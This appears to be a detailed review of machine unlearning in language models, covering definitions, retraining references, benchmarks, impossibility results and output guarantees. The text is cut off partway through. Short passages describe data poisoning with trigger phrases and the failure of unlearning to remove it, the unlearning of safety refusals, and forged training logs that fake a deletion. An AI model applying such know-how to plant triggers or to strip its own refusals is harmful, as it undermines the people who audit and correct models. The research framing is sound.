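# Defining what must be forgotten when removal targets knowledge rather than training records

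## From deleting records to removing knowledge

Machine unlearning is a family of techniques for removing something from a machine-learning model after training. Early work dealt with records. When a person withdrew her data from a company, the company had to remove it from its models as well as its files. Since about 2023, researchers have also tried to remove knowledge, including hazardous knowledge (knowledge that would materially help someone cause severe harm, for example with biological, chemical or cyber weapons). Nobody has a list of the records that carry such knowledge, so it is unclear what a successful removal would have removed.

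Knowledge is hard to remove from a language model partly because of how the model stores it. A language model is a program that predicts the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. It computes each prediction from its weights (or parameters), which are numbers, often many billions of them. During training, the model receives a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next word. An optimisation procedure then shifts the weights slightly to make the actual next word more probable. Training repeats this over trillions of words. Every passage shifts largely the same weights, starting from the values left by earlier passages.

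Deleting a record from a database is much easier than removing knowledge from a language model. A clerk can delete the row containing a customer's address without changing any other row, but a language model has no equivalent of a row. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) observe in *SoK* that learned knowledge and the influence of particular data both sit in the model's parameters. Real removal therefore requires changing those parameters. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, see some promise in research that locates the weights most responsible for a single fact. But a weight that matters for one fact will usually help to compute other answers too.

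### How the request grew

In May 2014 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a person may ask a search engine to drop links from its index. Google had removed 171,183 links by that October. Ken Liu (2024) remarks in *Machine Unlearning in 2024* that such requests were easy to act on because the provider kept the data in a structured form. Each link is an index entry that an engineer can delete.

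In *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*, the 2015 paper that gave the field its name, Cao and Yang wanted systems to do more than delete a record. They called for systems capable of "forgetting certain data and their lineages, completely and quickly". By lineage they meant the data, the computations that use it, and the further data that those computations produce. For instance, a system may use film ratings to work out which films resemble each other, then use those results to predict what another customer will like. One member of their laboratory had lent a laptop to a friend, who searched for the quiz show *Jeopardy!* The owner's phone then kept delivering news about the show, even after he had deleted the search from his history.

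Cao and Yang wanted models to be able to forget data for security as well as privacy. If an attacker plants misleading samples in the training data of a malware detector, the detector has to forget them before anyone can rely on it again. Retraining without the bad samples would work, but it took over a day for Zozzle, a detector of malicious JavaScript. Cao and Yang found a faster method for a large class of learning algorithms. They rewrote the algorithm so that the model depended on its training data only through a small number of sums. For example, a system that predicts a film's average rating needs only the total of all ratings and their number. To forget one rating, it subtracts that rating from the total and one from the count, then divides again. Zozzle could forget a sample in less than a second using sums of this kind.

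This works only where the algorithm adds up each record's contribution separately. When a language model is trained, each weight update depends on all the updates before it, so there is no separate term for a record that could be subtracted.

The law, meanwhile, still referred to data. Article 17 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), known as the GDPR, gives people a right to have their personal data erased "without undue delay". The right applies on several grounds, such as withdrawn consent or unlawful processing, with exceptions for freedom of expression and some research. A company that has made the data public must also take reasonable steps to tell others who process it that the person wants links and copies erased. The article does not mention trained models.

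In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy authorities, adopted an opinion on AI models. It held that a model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could identify the people whose data went into it, or extract their personal data by querying it. According to a summary by the law firm CMS, *EDPB Opinion 28/2024*, authorities may order a developer that broke the law in training to erase part or all of the dataset, or to retrain the model. Both remedies start from an identifiable body of data. The anonymity test is a little different because it concerns what someone could get out of the model.

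Much of the field's vocabulary comes from this record-based setting. The forget set is the material that the requester gives an unlearning method to remove, such as one user's posts. The retain set is what the model should keep, which in the simplest case is the rest of the training data. The retraining reference is the model that would result from training again without the forget set. For large language models, this reference is mostly hypothetical because, as Qiu and colleagues point out, full retraining is generally infeasible at that scale and outside auditors do not have the data.

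The retraining reference is also a milder standard than it may sound. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) stress in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* that a model that never saw the forget set may still get its examples right by generalising from the rest of its training data. If a newspaper withdrew one article reporting that Paris hosted the 2024 Olympics, a model trained without that article would still know where the Games took place from thousands of other texts.

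This may be acceptable to a newspaper that wants its article back, but it doesn't help someone who wants the knowledge itself removed. Such requests have become more common. Triantafillou and colleagues list as examples toxic language, social biases, artistic styles, the contents of the Harry Potter books, and knowledge that could help a malicious person develop weapons. Ken Liu sorts the motives into two groups, which he calls access revocation and model correction. In access revocation, someone wants data returned and may want proof. In model correction, a developer wants to repair a model that learned something undesirable, and may settle for one that seems safe enough in practice, without a formal guarantee.

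When the target is knowledge, a model may have learned it from many different sources. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt to stop a model from generating Harry Potter content, regardless of whether it had learned that content from the books, blog posts or news articles. Researchers usually handle such a request by assembling passages about the subject as the forget set. These passages are only a sample of the target, and the same sample can fit more than one target. Fifty passages about Harry Potter fit both "forget Harry Potter" and "forget stories about wizards at boarding school".

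The same gap is more serious for weapons. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, ask whether a model that must forget how to assist with bomb-making should lose only step-by-step instructions or also broadly relevant chemistry. Inspecting the training data cannot settle this question, because it is a policy decision.

### Facts, rules and two kinds of provenance

To say more precisely what a request covers, it helps to have a notation for facts. A common one writes each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. Take a small family:

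- (Ruth, parent of, Daniel)
- (Daniel, parent of, Mia)

A rule states that certain facts together imply another fact. For example, if X is a parent of Y, and Y is a parent of Z, then X is a grandparent of Z. Applying this rule to the two triples gives the derived fact (Ruth, grandparent of, Mia). The deductive closure of a set of facts contains those facts and everything the rules derive from them, including anything that follows from facts already derived. Here the closure contains the two original triples and the derived one.

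Suppose a removal request names (Ruth, grandparent of, Mia) as the target fact. It can't be deleted from the original list because it was never there. Forbidding the sentence "Ruth is Mia's grandmother" also changes little, as long as anyone can infer it from the two parent facts and the rule. Preventing that inference requires removing one of the parent facts, and somebody may have good reason to keep either one.

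The triples are a way to write down what a person wants removed. Using them doesn't imply that a language model contains triples, or that it applies rules the way a logician would. Researchers have to test a given model to find out how far it can combine the facts it holds.

The example also helps clarify "provenance," which causes a lot of confusion because it has two largely unrelated meanings in this area.

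The first is record origin, the document or source a training example came from. Privacy regulators care about this one. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft that the board adopted in July for public consultation, recommend that developers scrape from reliable sources and timestamp what they collect. They also suggest an inventory of the data as one way to avoid collecting too much. A developer with good records could say that (Ruth, parent of, Daniel) was scraped from a certain genealogy website on a certain day.

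Derivation provenance, an idea from database theory, is a formal account of which combinations of facts yield a derived fact. For (Ruth, grandparent of, Mia), the account includes the two parent facts and shows that the derivation needs both. Suppose the list also held (Ruth, grandparent of, Leo) and (Leo, full sibling of, Mia), with a rule that full siblings share their grandparents. The account would then include a second, independent derivation of the same fact, which would still work if someone deleted (Daniel, parent of, Mia).

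A fact can have either kind of provenance without the other. If no document states that Ruth is Mia's grandmother, that fact has no record origin, even though its derivation is plain. Conversely, a perfect inventory of web pages would not show which of their contents combine to yield something that none of them states. Cao and Yang's lineage is somewhat closer to derivation provenance, since it follows data through the computations that use it. But it traces a record's effects forwards, whereas someone who wants a fact removed has to work back from the fact to whatever supports it.

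### Three questions for any definition

Yoon and colleagues offer "Paris is the capital of France" as a harmless target for testing definitions. It can also be written as the triple (Paris, capital of, France). Anyone defining removal of this fact has to answer three questions about neighbouring facts.

A definition has to settle whether facts that imply the target must also be removed. Suppose the target is "Paris is the capital of France." The statement "Paris is both the capital and the largest city of France" implies the target on its own, so a removal that left it intact would accomplish very little. But the statement also includes the fact that Paris is the largest city in France, which nobody asked to remove, so the definition has to specify whether to remove the whole statement or only part of it.

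Removing a fact requires deciding which rewordings count as the same fact. "France has Paris as its capital" and "Paris est la capitale de la France" seem to be easy cases, since they express the same triple in different words. "The French government has its seat in Paris" is harder because it sounds like a paraphrase, but a capital is not always the seat of government. The Dutch capital is Amsterdam, for example, while the Dutch government sits in The Hague. A well-known fact also appears in many forms. In 2024, Ken Liu gave the example "Biden is the US president", which he found dispersed through news articles, books, casual text messages and his own post. He doubted that anyone could ever unlearn all the occurrences.

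A definition of what must be forgotten should say whether it covers conclusions that depend on other knowledge. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that must forget that Paris is the capital of France should also avoid the statement "the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France". They call that statement entailed, though deriving it also requires a second fact, (Eiffel Tower, located in, Paris). Someone who knows both statements about the tower, and that it stands in only one city, can conclude that Paris is the capital, though neither statement is enough alone. If a definition requires that the target can't be inferred this way, the model must forget either the entailed statement or the tower's location, and the same choice arises for the Louvre and every other landmark in the city.

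It is not obvious how far a request to remove knowledge extends. Ken Liu asks, half-jokingly, whether unlearning Joe Biden also entails unlearning the colour of Biden's cat. Liu and colleagues point out that deciding what falls within a removal request requires determining when facts logically imply one another, which is often difficult.

The literature contains three views of what the target is. In the first, the target is the influence of the training data to be forgotten, and removal succeeds when the resulting model matches, exactly or nearly, a model retrained without that data. In the second, the target is the model's output, and removal succeeds when the model no longer gives out the information, even if its weights still hold it. This outcome is called suppression. In the third, called deep unlearning, the target is every derivation of a fact, and removal succeeds when the fact no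 longer follows from the facts the model retains.

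## The view that the target is the influence of training data

The oldest of the three views is that forgetting means undoing the effect of certain training data on a model. Its recent defenders disagree about which data. Yoon and colleagues accept only an exactly specified forget set. Triantafillou and colleagues also define a broader goal, in which the forget set is a sample of what must be forgotten.

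### Removing a specified forget set

The retraining reference is a model trained on D∖F, the training data D without the forget set F. Yoon and colleagues reserve the word "unlearning" for methods whose result matches that reference.

Training is partly random because the starting weights and the order of the examples vary from run to run, so training twice on the same data gives two slightly different models. A precise definition therefore has to compare all the models that each procedure could produce and how probable each one is. Let U be the model produced by unlearning and R the model produced by retraining. Unlearning is exact if U and R have the same probability distribution for every choice of D and F. Someone given one of the two models could then only guess which procedure produced it.

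Developers can rarely achieve this with large models, so most research aims for an approximation. A popular version comes from differential privacy, a mathematical standard that limits how much a published result can reveal about any one person. It uses two small numbers, ε (epsilon) and δ (delta). Unlearning is (ε, δ)-approximate if both of these inequalities hold for every set T of possible models:

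- Pr[U in T] ≤ e^ε × Pr[R in T] + δ
- Pr[R in T] ≤ e^ε × Pr[U in T] + δ

Here Pr[U in T] is the probability that unlearning produces a model in T. The set T might contain all the models that answer a certain question correctly. The factor e^ε, which is slightly above 1 when ε is small, limits the ratio between the two probabilities. The term δ allows a small extra difference, which matters mostly for rare outcomes. If ε and δ are both zero, unlearning is exact.

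Suppose ε is 0.1 and δ is 0.001, and retraining would, 20% of the time, produce a model that answers the question correctly. Unlearning must then produce such a model between about 18.0% and 22.2% of the time. A method that always left the model unable to answer would fail, because retraining preserves the answer in a fifth of cases. Yoon and colleagues insist that the comparison be with retraining on D∖F, but they don't insist on this measure of closeness, and a researcher could compare the models' answers instead of their weights.

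Training on F can also produce an ability that extends well beyond the examples in F, which Yoon and colleagues call a derived capability. For example, several AI companies forbid customers to train competing models on their outputs. Suppose a developer trains a model on another company's worked solutions to mathematical problems (known as reasoning traces) anyway, the model becomes better at mathematics in general, and the other company demands removal. The developer could make the model refuse the original problems, and the traces would then seem to be gone in a test on those problems, but the model would still be better at other problems. Under the retraining definition, it may keep that improvement only if a model trained without the traces would have it too.

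Data poisoning is an example of the same point from security. An attacker plants samples in the training data so that, for example, a certain phrase later triggers a wrong answer. The attacker wants the trigger to work and doesn't care whether the model can recite the samples. Yoon and colleagues cite experiments by Pawelczyk and others that tested unlearning methods on a forget set consisting entirely of poisoned samples. The methods often failed to remove the poison's effect, across several kinds of attack and model architectures.

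Under this definition, unlearning must also remove anything useful that the model learned from F and would not have learned from the rest of the data. A method that preserved this knowledge might be a better product, but Yoon and colleagues would not call it unlearning.

Yoon and colleagues also would not use "unlearning" for removing knowledge. Even if a developer wrote the unwanted knowledge down as a graph of facts, with rules for what follows from them, she would still have to decide how far the removal should spread. That is a policy choice, as in the bomb-making example. They think the work is worth doing, but prefer names such as suppression, editing or refusal. They would tolerate "unlearning" as an umbrella term with qualifiers ("data unlearning", "behaviour unlearning"), provided that anyone who uses a qualifier provides the right kind of evidence for it. Their objection to the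 word matters less than their claim that deletion has an objective standard of success once F is fixed, whereas somebody has to choose the standard for knowledge removal.

### Untraining and unlearning

Triantafillou and colleagues think that the broader goal can also have a retrained model as its reference. They distinguish training, which fits a model to a finite list of examples, from learning, which has taken place if the model also does well on new examples of the same kind. They correspondingly define *untraining* as reversing the effect of training on the given examples, and *unlearning* as removing the whole sub-distribution, or wider population, from which those examples came. Yoon and colleagues use "unlearning" to mean what Triantafillou and colleagues call "untraining".

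They illustrate this with a dataset of shapes. The forget set contains two circles and a star, and the remaining data has several more circles but few stars. After perfect untraining, the model still gets both circles right, because the other circles taught it about circles, but it gets the star wrong. After perfect unlearning of "being a circle or a star", it gets every circle and star wrong, including those outside the forget set, and every other shape right. (The illustration assumes that a model which had never seen a circle or a star would misjudge them all.)

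The star behaves differently from the circles because the model had memorised it. A standard score for this, which Triantafillou and colleagues take from Vitaly Feldman, is the difference between two probabilities:

- memorisation of x = Pr[a model trained on D gets x right] − Pr[a model trained on D without x gets x right]

If a photograph of a cat is mislabelled "chair", a model will give it that label only if it saw that very photograph in training, so the photograph's memorization score is close to 1. An ordinary photograph labelled "cat" scores close to 0, because the model can learn the label from thousands of other cats. If a forget set contains only ordinary examples, the correct way to untrain them is to leave the model unchanged, even though the person requesting the deletion may have wanted the knowledge removed.

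Unlearning in the broader sense needs one more set, G, which contains all the examples in D that capture B, the behaviour or concept to remove. The forget set F is a representative subset of G. An unlearning method receives the trained model, F and D, and should produce a model indistinguishable from one retrained on D∖G, so it has to generalise from F to the rest of G. If F includes all of G, untraining and unlearning are the same.

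The weakness, as the Harry Potter passages showed, is that F does not determine G. If the data contains circles, stars, triangles and squares, then two circles and a star could equally be examples of "circles and stars" or "everything except squares". Each reading gives a different G and therefore a different retrained model, and no method can match both. Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge that a partial forget set does not uniquely specify the behaviour. A requester can narrow the options by naming things to keep, such as a few triangles, but someone still has to specify what the examples represent. On this point, their version is close to the policy choice that Yoon and colleagues describe.

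Generalising from F is also hard in practice. Triantafillou and colleagues cite experiments by Goel and others on removing corrupted training data, in which methods designed for a complete list of the corrupted examples failed badly when given only part of it. How large F must be relative to G is an open question.

When the target is a derived fact, it is unclear which documents belong in G. Suppose the target is that Ruth is Mia's grandmother. Documents that state this belong in G, but documents that state only one of the two parent-child facts that imply it may or may not. The definition refers to examples that "capture" a behaviour, which doesn't determine whether these documents qualify.

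Some abilities may have no suitable G. Triantafillou and colleagues give the example of edge detection, which a model can learn from almost any images. They restrict their definition to cases where removing a well-defined part of the data gives a meaningful reference.

*Distributional Machine Unlearning via Selective Data Removal* (Allouah, Guerraoui and Koyejo, 2025) avoids the need for a complete list by using two probability distributions, one to remove and one to preserve. The developer deletes samples until the remaining data is statistically far from the first distribution but still close to the second. Deleting the most distinctive samples requires fewer deletions than choosing samples at random. However, the method assumes that someone can supply both distributions, which is another form of the difficulty with G.

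### Facts with more than one source

As with the withdrawn article about the Paris Olympics, a model retrained without a document can still reproduce a fact from it if another document contains that fact. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) built the DUSK benchmark to study this. They invented 120 professors and wrote five documents about them in different styles, such as an interview and a career timeline. Sixty professors appear in all five documents, and each document also has twelve of its own. The forget set is one whole document, so a model retrained without it should lose the facts about that document's own twelve professors and keep those about the shared sixty.

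Jeung and colleagues trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on all five documents, and another copy on the four that remained. They tried nine unlearning methods on the first model. Gradient ascent reverses training, shifting the weights to make the forget set less probable. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) is a milder variant that treats the passages as answers to avoid and uses the original model as a baseline. Representation misdirection (RMU) disrupts the model's internal activity on the forget set. TAU applies gradient ascent to the most memorised passages, then subtracts the change in weights that extra training on the forget set would cause. The scores below measure the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones, out of 100.

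| Model | Facts only in the removed document | Facts in all five documents |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 83.8 | 98.6 |
| Retrained without the document | 5.2 | 98.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.3 | 50.7 |
| NPO | 43.0 | 73.4 |
| RMU | 55.1 | 74.0 |
| TAU | 27.5 | 33.5 |

None of the methods came close to matching the retrained model. The experiment's design partly explains the damage to shared facts, since Jeung and colleagues ran each method until its score on facts unique to the other four documents fell below 70. Even after that much damage, every method left far more of the removed document's own facts in place than retraining did.

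The retrained model's 98.3 matters just as much for the definition, because it is the right result for an author who wants the document withdrawn but hardly helps someone who wants the facts removed. Yoon and colleagues accept this consequence. They argue that a model should be able to answer from data it was allowed to be trained on, and that asking it not to answer is a policy request. They similarly expect that a retrained model may make up a wrong answer where it used to give the right one, because evidence has been removed. Critics concerned mainly with what users can get out of a model disagree and reject the retrained model as the reference.

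Under the broader definition of Triantafillou and colleagues, the remedy would be to put the matching passages from all five documents into G, which is easy when the professors are invented.

### Finding the records

Identifying the data to forget is much harder in a real training corpus. In *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) studied how a request that names a song or a book can be turned into a forget set. They considered only word-for-word reproduction, so the model could still know who wrote the work and what it is about. Even then, the relevant text was widely scattered. Five-word sequences that also occurred in one training corpus covered 94.2% of *Never Gonna Give You Up*, with matches in at least 147 documents. Its lyrics appear in a Python file, a news report about a flash mob and a review of a sandwich. Some of the text in a work can also be older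 than the work itself. About a fifth of a new song by The Weeknd matched a corpus from before its release, because the song quotes a poem from 1910.

Jha and colleagues tested three ways of building forget sets by searching a corpus for the requested text. They used six models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and each request covered 50 works. They divided the works into overlapping 200-character windows and counted a window as extractable if the model, given the first half, assigned the exact second half a probability of at least 0.001. Unlearning the forget sets built by search with SimNPO, a simplified version of NPO, removed about 21% of the extractable windows in the requested works and 23% to 26% of those in works that nobody had asked to suppress.

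Better searching would not have solved the problem. When Jha and colleagues used the test windows themselves as the forget set, rather than search results, SimNPO removed 99.4% of the extractable windows in the requested works but also 86.3% of those in the others. Average scores on six general tests fell by 5.5 percentage points. The choice of method also mattered. On three of the models, using the same forget sets from one of the searches, SimNPO suppressed 10.5% of the requested windows, while another method, UNDIAL, suppressed 98.2% of them and 83.5% of the windows outside the request.

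These figures measure reproduction of text, and Jha and colleagues did not retrain any models for comparison. The experiment therefore can't show how far each result was from the retraining reference, although a model retrained without 50 works would presumably still know most of the others. It does suggest that specifying F involves judgement even for a very narrow request, because somebody has to decide whether the sandwich review counts as part of the song. Yoon and colleagues could correctly answer that the reference is objective once that decision is made, but the decision itself looks a lot like a policy choice.

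Retraining experiments raise the same difficulty. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch and collected sequences of 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) whose second half the models could complete exactly from the first. They then deleted every exact copy of these sequences from the data and trained again. The new models still completed about 40% of the sequences. Models trained after stricter filtering, which also deleted partial matches, completed about 1%. Some of these remaining sequences had near-duplicates or shorter fragments elsewhere in the data, and others followed predictable patterns such as counting. Liu and colleagues conclude that no single rule about overlap captures what it means for a text to be in the training data. The retraining definition is compatible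 with saying either that the near-duplicates belonged in the forget set all along, or that the deletion succeeded and what the model learned from the remaining data was legitimate.

In *From Domains to Instances*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) distinguish a "real" forget set, which contains records from the training data, from an "ideal" one that adds paraphrases and logical consequences, including sentences that appear nowhere in the data. The ideal set probably describes what a requester wants, but it doesn't fit well with retraining, because a sentence that was never in the data had no influence and leaving it out changes nothing. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this and keep retraining without the real set as the most feasible reference. They use the extra sentences as material for unlearning methods, and their tool, BiForget, prompts the model itself to produce variants of what it should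 forget.

When the request comes from a contributor, a developer with good records can at least identify what that person wrote. *OriginBlame* (Xue, 2026) presents a system that attaches authorship, the "record origin" kind of provenance described earlier, to each training record and preserves it while a developer processes the data. In a sample of 10,000 records from Chinese Wikipedia, one person had contributed to 99. A developer who knew only that this person was somewhere in the dataset would have to discard all 10,000 records, about 101 times as many as necessary. For a bot that had contributed to 7,953 records, discarding everything would delete only about 1.3 times as many as necessary. The system has to be in place from the start, because it can't recover authorship that a developer has already lost.

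Xue then tested whether these exact forget sets make unlearning work better, using three contributors and a model with 1.7 billion parameters. The results were mixed. Removing a contributor's records with NPO harmed the model's predictions on the data to be kept less than removing equally many random records did. Perplexity on that data, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text, rose from 5.0 to between 6.3 and 7.0 with the exact sets and to between 7.4 and 7.5 with the random sets. But the model could still reconstruct 50% to 88% of the answers in the contributors' records from partial prompts, compared with 5% to 45% for the random sets, so by this measure it forgot the random records far more thoroughly.

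Xue calls the shortfall a "transformation gap" and suggests that the model had absorbed the knowledge beyond the boundaries of individual records. Unlearning that was too weak could also explain the shortfall, and each result comes from a single run. Still, the likely problem is that different Wikipedia contributors write about the same facts, and a list of who wrote what does not show which records support the same fact.

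### The order of training

Even with a perfect forget set, most practical methods may be unable to match retraining. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) studied what they call local methods, which adjust the model using only the forget set. Gradient ascent, NPO and SimNPO are all local. These methods are attractive because they never have to process a language model's enormous retain set.

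Developers train language models in stages, for example on general text, then on following instructions, then on refusing dangerous requests. Two models that go through the same stages in different orders end up with different weights. A local method without access to this history applies the same procedure to both.

Yu and colleagues prove their result for linear regression, a much simpler kind of model, with more weights than it needs to fit the data. Let θ be the list of weights, X the inputs of the k forget examples, y their correct outputs and η the size of each step. One step of gradient ascent increases the error on the forget set:

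- new θ = θ + (2η/k) Xᵀ(Xθ − y)

Now take two models with different histories and subtract one equation from the other. The y terms are the same for both and cancel out. If Δ is the difference between the two lists of weights, what remains is:

- new Δ = Δ + MΔ, where M = (2η/k) XᵀX

Multiplying by M picks out the part of the difference that affects predictions on the forget set. Each step enlarges that part and leaves the rest unchanged. If each step multiplied that part by 1.5, it would grow from 0.1 to about 5.8 in ten steps. Yu and colleagues show that the two models' predictions on other inputs must eventually diverge exponentially too. At some point, their predictions are too far apart for both models to be close to the same retrained model.

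The experiments matter more than the theorem. Researchers already knew that gradient ascent ruins a language model if it runs for long enough, and in practice they stop early, so the theorem alone is not very alarming. Yu and colleagues took five Llama and Qwen models with roughly 1 to 14 billion parameters and trained each in four stages, on instructions, facts about invented authors, mathematics and safety refusals. They made four versions of each model, changing only the position of the safety stage, and then used three local methods to unlearn the refusals. The other three stages always came in the same order, so retraining without the safety stage would give all four versions the same reference model. Yet the versions diverged within a few steps. In the two largest models, the effect on mathematical accuracy varied by more than 20 percentage points depending on the order. Forgetting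 was nearly always slowest when the safety stage had come last.

The order of training also affected whether paraphrases disappeared. In a smaller experiment, Yu and colleagues taught a Llama model with 3 billion parameters two differently worded answers to each of 40 unsafe prompts, along with a refusal. They repeated the training in six different orders, each time using gradient ascent to unlearn one of the two wordings. In four of the six cases, only that wording became improbable. In the other two, both wordings became less probable than the refusal. The same method, applied to the same examples, had removed a particular wording in some models and something closer to its meaning in others, so a developer can't infer from the method alone whether paraphrases are gone. An experiment with one small model and 40 prompts is too limited to show which orders are preferable.

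Yu and colleagues conclude that, for models trained in stages, a method that is local and doesn't use training history can't be equivalent to retraining. Their result doesn't rule out methods that use the retain set, prepare for deletion during training, or have stronger access to the model or data. Cao and Yang's method of keeping running sums is an early example of such preparation.

Yoon and colleagues have a more general reply to complaints that the reference is out of reach. A goal can be hard to achieve and still correctly describe what a deletion request requires. Where full retraining is impossible, they ask researchers to name a substitute and justify it, such as a smaller retrained model or a saved copy from before F entered the training. If the developer trained in stages, added the forget set in the last one, and kept a copy from just before it, that copy is already the retraining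 reference and no further training is needed. This shortcut is not available for data that entered during the first months of general training.

### Exposing the data that remains

Cohen, Kohen and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning*, raise a different problem, which is that even perfect retraining can harm people who never asked for anything to be deleted. Suppose five employees earn 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 thousand, and their company publishes the median, 30 thousand. Alice, who earns 50 thousand, withdraws her data, and the company recomputes the median from the remaining four salaries. If it uses the lower of the two middle values, the new median is 20 thousand, and everyone who sees it learns that one of the others earns exactly that amount.

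An exact median is arguably not private even before any deletion, so Cohen and colleagues constructed a task that is safe until deletions begin. In simplified form, the dataset contains people's records and some blank markers, and the number of markers determines which batch of statistical questions about the people the system must answer. The answers are only approximate, and a single batch reveals very little about anyone. But an attacker who owns the markers can delete them one by one. A system that faithfully retrains after each deletion must then answer a new batch, until the attacker can reconstruct almost the entire dataset. The number of markers needed must grow with the size of the dataset, but can do so extremely slowly.

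The task is artificial, and the attack works only if the attacker sees a new result after each deletion. The attack has little bearing on removing dangerous knowledge, but it matters for privacy, where the retraining reference originated. It shows that matching the reference does not guarantee privacy for people whose data remains in the training set.

Cohen and colleagues propose a further requirement, called being undeleted-safe. Someone who knows only the first published result and the deleted records should be able to simulate all the later results, so that those results reveal nothing new about the remaining data. The median fails because nobody can work out the new median of 20 from the old median of 30 and Alice's deleted salary of 50. A published total passes because anyone who knows that the five salaries add up to 150 can subtract Alice's 50 to get the new total of 100. Several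 existing methods can meet the requirement, including Cao and Yang's if the developer adds enough random noise to the sums at the start.

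## The view that the target is what the model says

On the second view, a model has forgotten enough when it reliably does not disclose the target, even if its weights still encode it. In *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026) prefer a model that was trained on a person's data but demonstrably does not reveal it to one that was never trained on the data but might reveal it. They raise three objections to using a retrained model as the standard and propose statistical guarantees about outputs instead.

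### Similar weights, different behaviour

Many unlearning methods aim for weights close to those of a retrained model. Alkhatib and colleagues object that two models with nearly the same weights can behave very differently. Their simplest example is a model that multiplies its input x by two weights, a and b. If a is 1,000 and x is 1, raising b by 0.01 changes the output by 10. In a deep network, where each layer feeds the next, such changes can compound.

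To test this, they took five image classifiers and flipped the sign of randomly chosen weights in the first layer, keeping the distance between the original and altered weights below 2% of the size of all the weights. They then compared each model's labels for 5,000 photographs before and after the change.

| Model | Change in weights | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) | Photographs whose label changed |
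|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.31% | 19.5 | 34.1% |
| RepVGG-A2 | 1.72% | 71.4 | 94.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 1.99% | 11.9 | 23.6% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 1.56% | 81.9 | 99.1% |
| EffNet-B0 | 1.81% | 15.3 | 30.4% |

These results are less surprising than the small distances suggest. In ConvNeXt-T, each first-layer weight had a 50% chance of flipping, which wrecks the layer that every later layer depends on. Unlearning methods don't work this way, but the experiment still shows that distance between weights is a poor measure of success.

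The objection doesn't count against the (ε, δ) definition, which Alkhatib and colleagues also criticise, because small values of ε and δ limit differences in behaviour too. A better version of the objection is that they limit behaviour only relative to a retrained model. A user who knows that the two models behave alike still doesn't know how often either would reveal her address. To find out, the developer may have to retrain the model, which unlearning was meant to avoid.

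### Forged proofs of deletion

The forgery objection comes from Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*. Each training step computes a change to the model's weights for each example in a small batch, then applies the average. Different batches can have nearly the same average. If two examples give changes of 2 and 6 to some weight, and two others give 3 and 5, either pair changes the weight by 4.

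Suppose a developer has to prove a deletion by giving an auditor a training log, which lists the batch used at each step and the resulting weights. The auditor repeats some steps and checks that the weights match, within small rounding errors. A dishonest developer can keep the old model and edit the log, replacing every batch that contained the deleted record with another that produces almost the same weight update. The log then appears to show training without the record, although the weights have not changed.

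Alkhatib and colleagues conclude that matching a retrained model is an empty goal, even if the match is perfect. Thudi and colleagues conclude instead that unlearning is a property of the procedure and that outsiders need to audit the procedure.

It is also unclear how well forgery works in practice. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) compared the errors in forged steps with ordinary rounding differences between repeated runs. When the forger had to replace a whole batch, the errors were at least 10,000 times larger than the rounding differences in two common number formats, and about 100 times larger in a less precise one. Replacing a single example in a large batch sometimes came close to escaping detection, but not consistently throughout training. However, rounding differences can be 100 times larger when the auditor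 uses a different graphics chip from the developer's, so too strict a tolerance would reject a genuine log.

Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, give a theoretical reason to expect that forgery can be detected. Under fairly mild conditions, the data points that could stand in for a given one are a vanishingly small share of all possible points, so a forger would need unusual data that an auditor could look for. *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes defences against two published forging methods as part of a system based on zero-knowledge proofs, which let a developer show that a computation was correct without revealing the data.

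Forgery weakens the evidence for deletion, but it doesn't make deletion the wrong goal. Alkhatib and colleagues make a stronger argument when they say that outputs are easier to audit, since anyone with suitable test questions can check them without a training log. The auditor would still need to know that the model under test is the one customers use.

### Unwanted output from a clean model

The most serious objection is that a retrained model can still produce the unwanted output. Alkhatib and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on photographs with Creative Commons licences. When they asked it for SpongeBob SquarePants, it drew a yellow figure with two front teeth, a white shirt and a tie. The copyright owner might well complain, yet the training data contained no unlicensed picture to delete. However, Alkhatib and colleagues also show a training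 picture for each character they tried, and they suspect that the model learned from freely licensed pictures with some of the characters' features. The owner could ask for those pictures to be deleted too, which makes the example less clear-cut.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions*, found something similar in a language model retrained without 400 questions and answers about invented authors. It still revealed the missing information in response to 23.75% of direct questions, compared with 98.25% for the original model. When asked how the city of Baku had inspired one author, the retrained model mentioned the city's rich history, diverse culture and lively atmosphere, which was close to the deleted answer. This was probably a guess based on the city's name, so one could reasonably say that nothing leaked,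 but someone who wanted the answer kept private would hardly care how the model had arrived at it.

### Guarantees about outputs

Alkhatib and colleagues want guarantees that a user can understand, for example that a system reveals her private information with a probability of at most 1%. Their model for this is conformal prediction, a statistical method that replaces a single guess with a set of guesses that contains the right answer with a chosen probability. The version they describe, split conformal prediction, has four steps:

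1. Set aside n labelled examples that the model did not train on, known as calibration examples.
2. Score how badly the model does on each one. For a classifier, the score can be 1 minus the probability that it gives to the correct label.
3. Choose an acceptable error rate α and sort the scores from lowest to highest. The threshold is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
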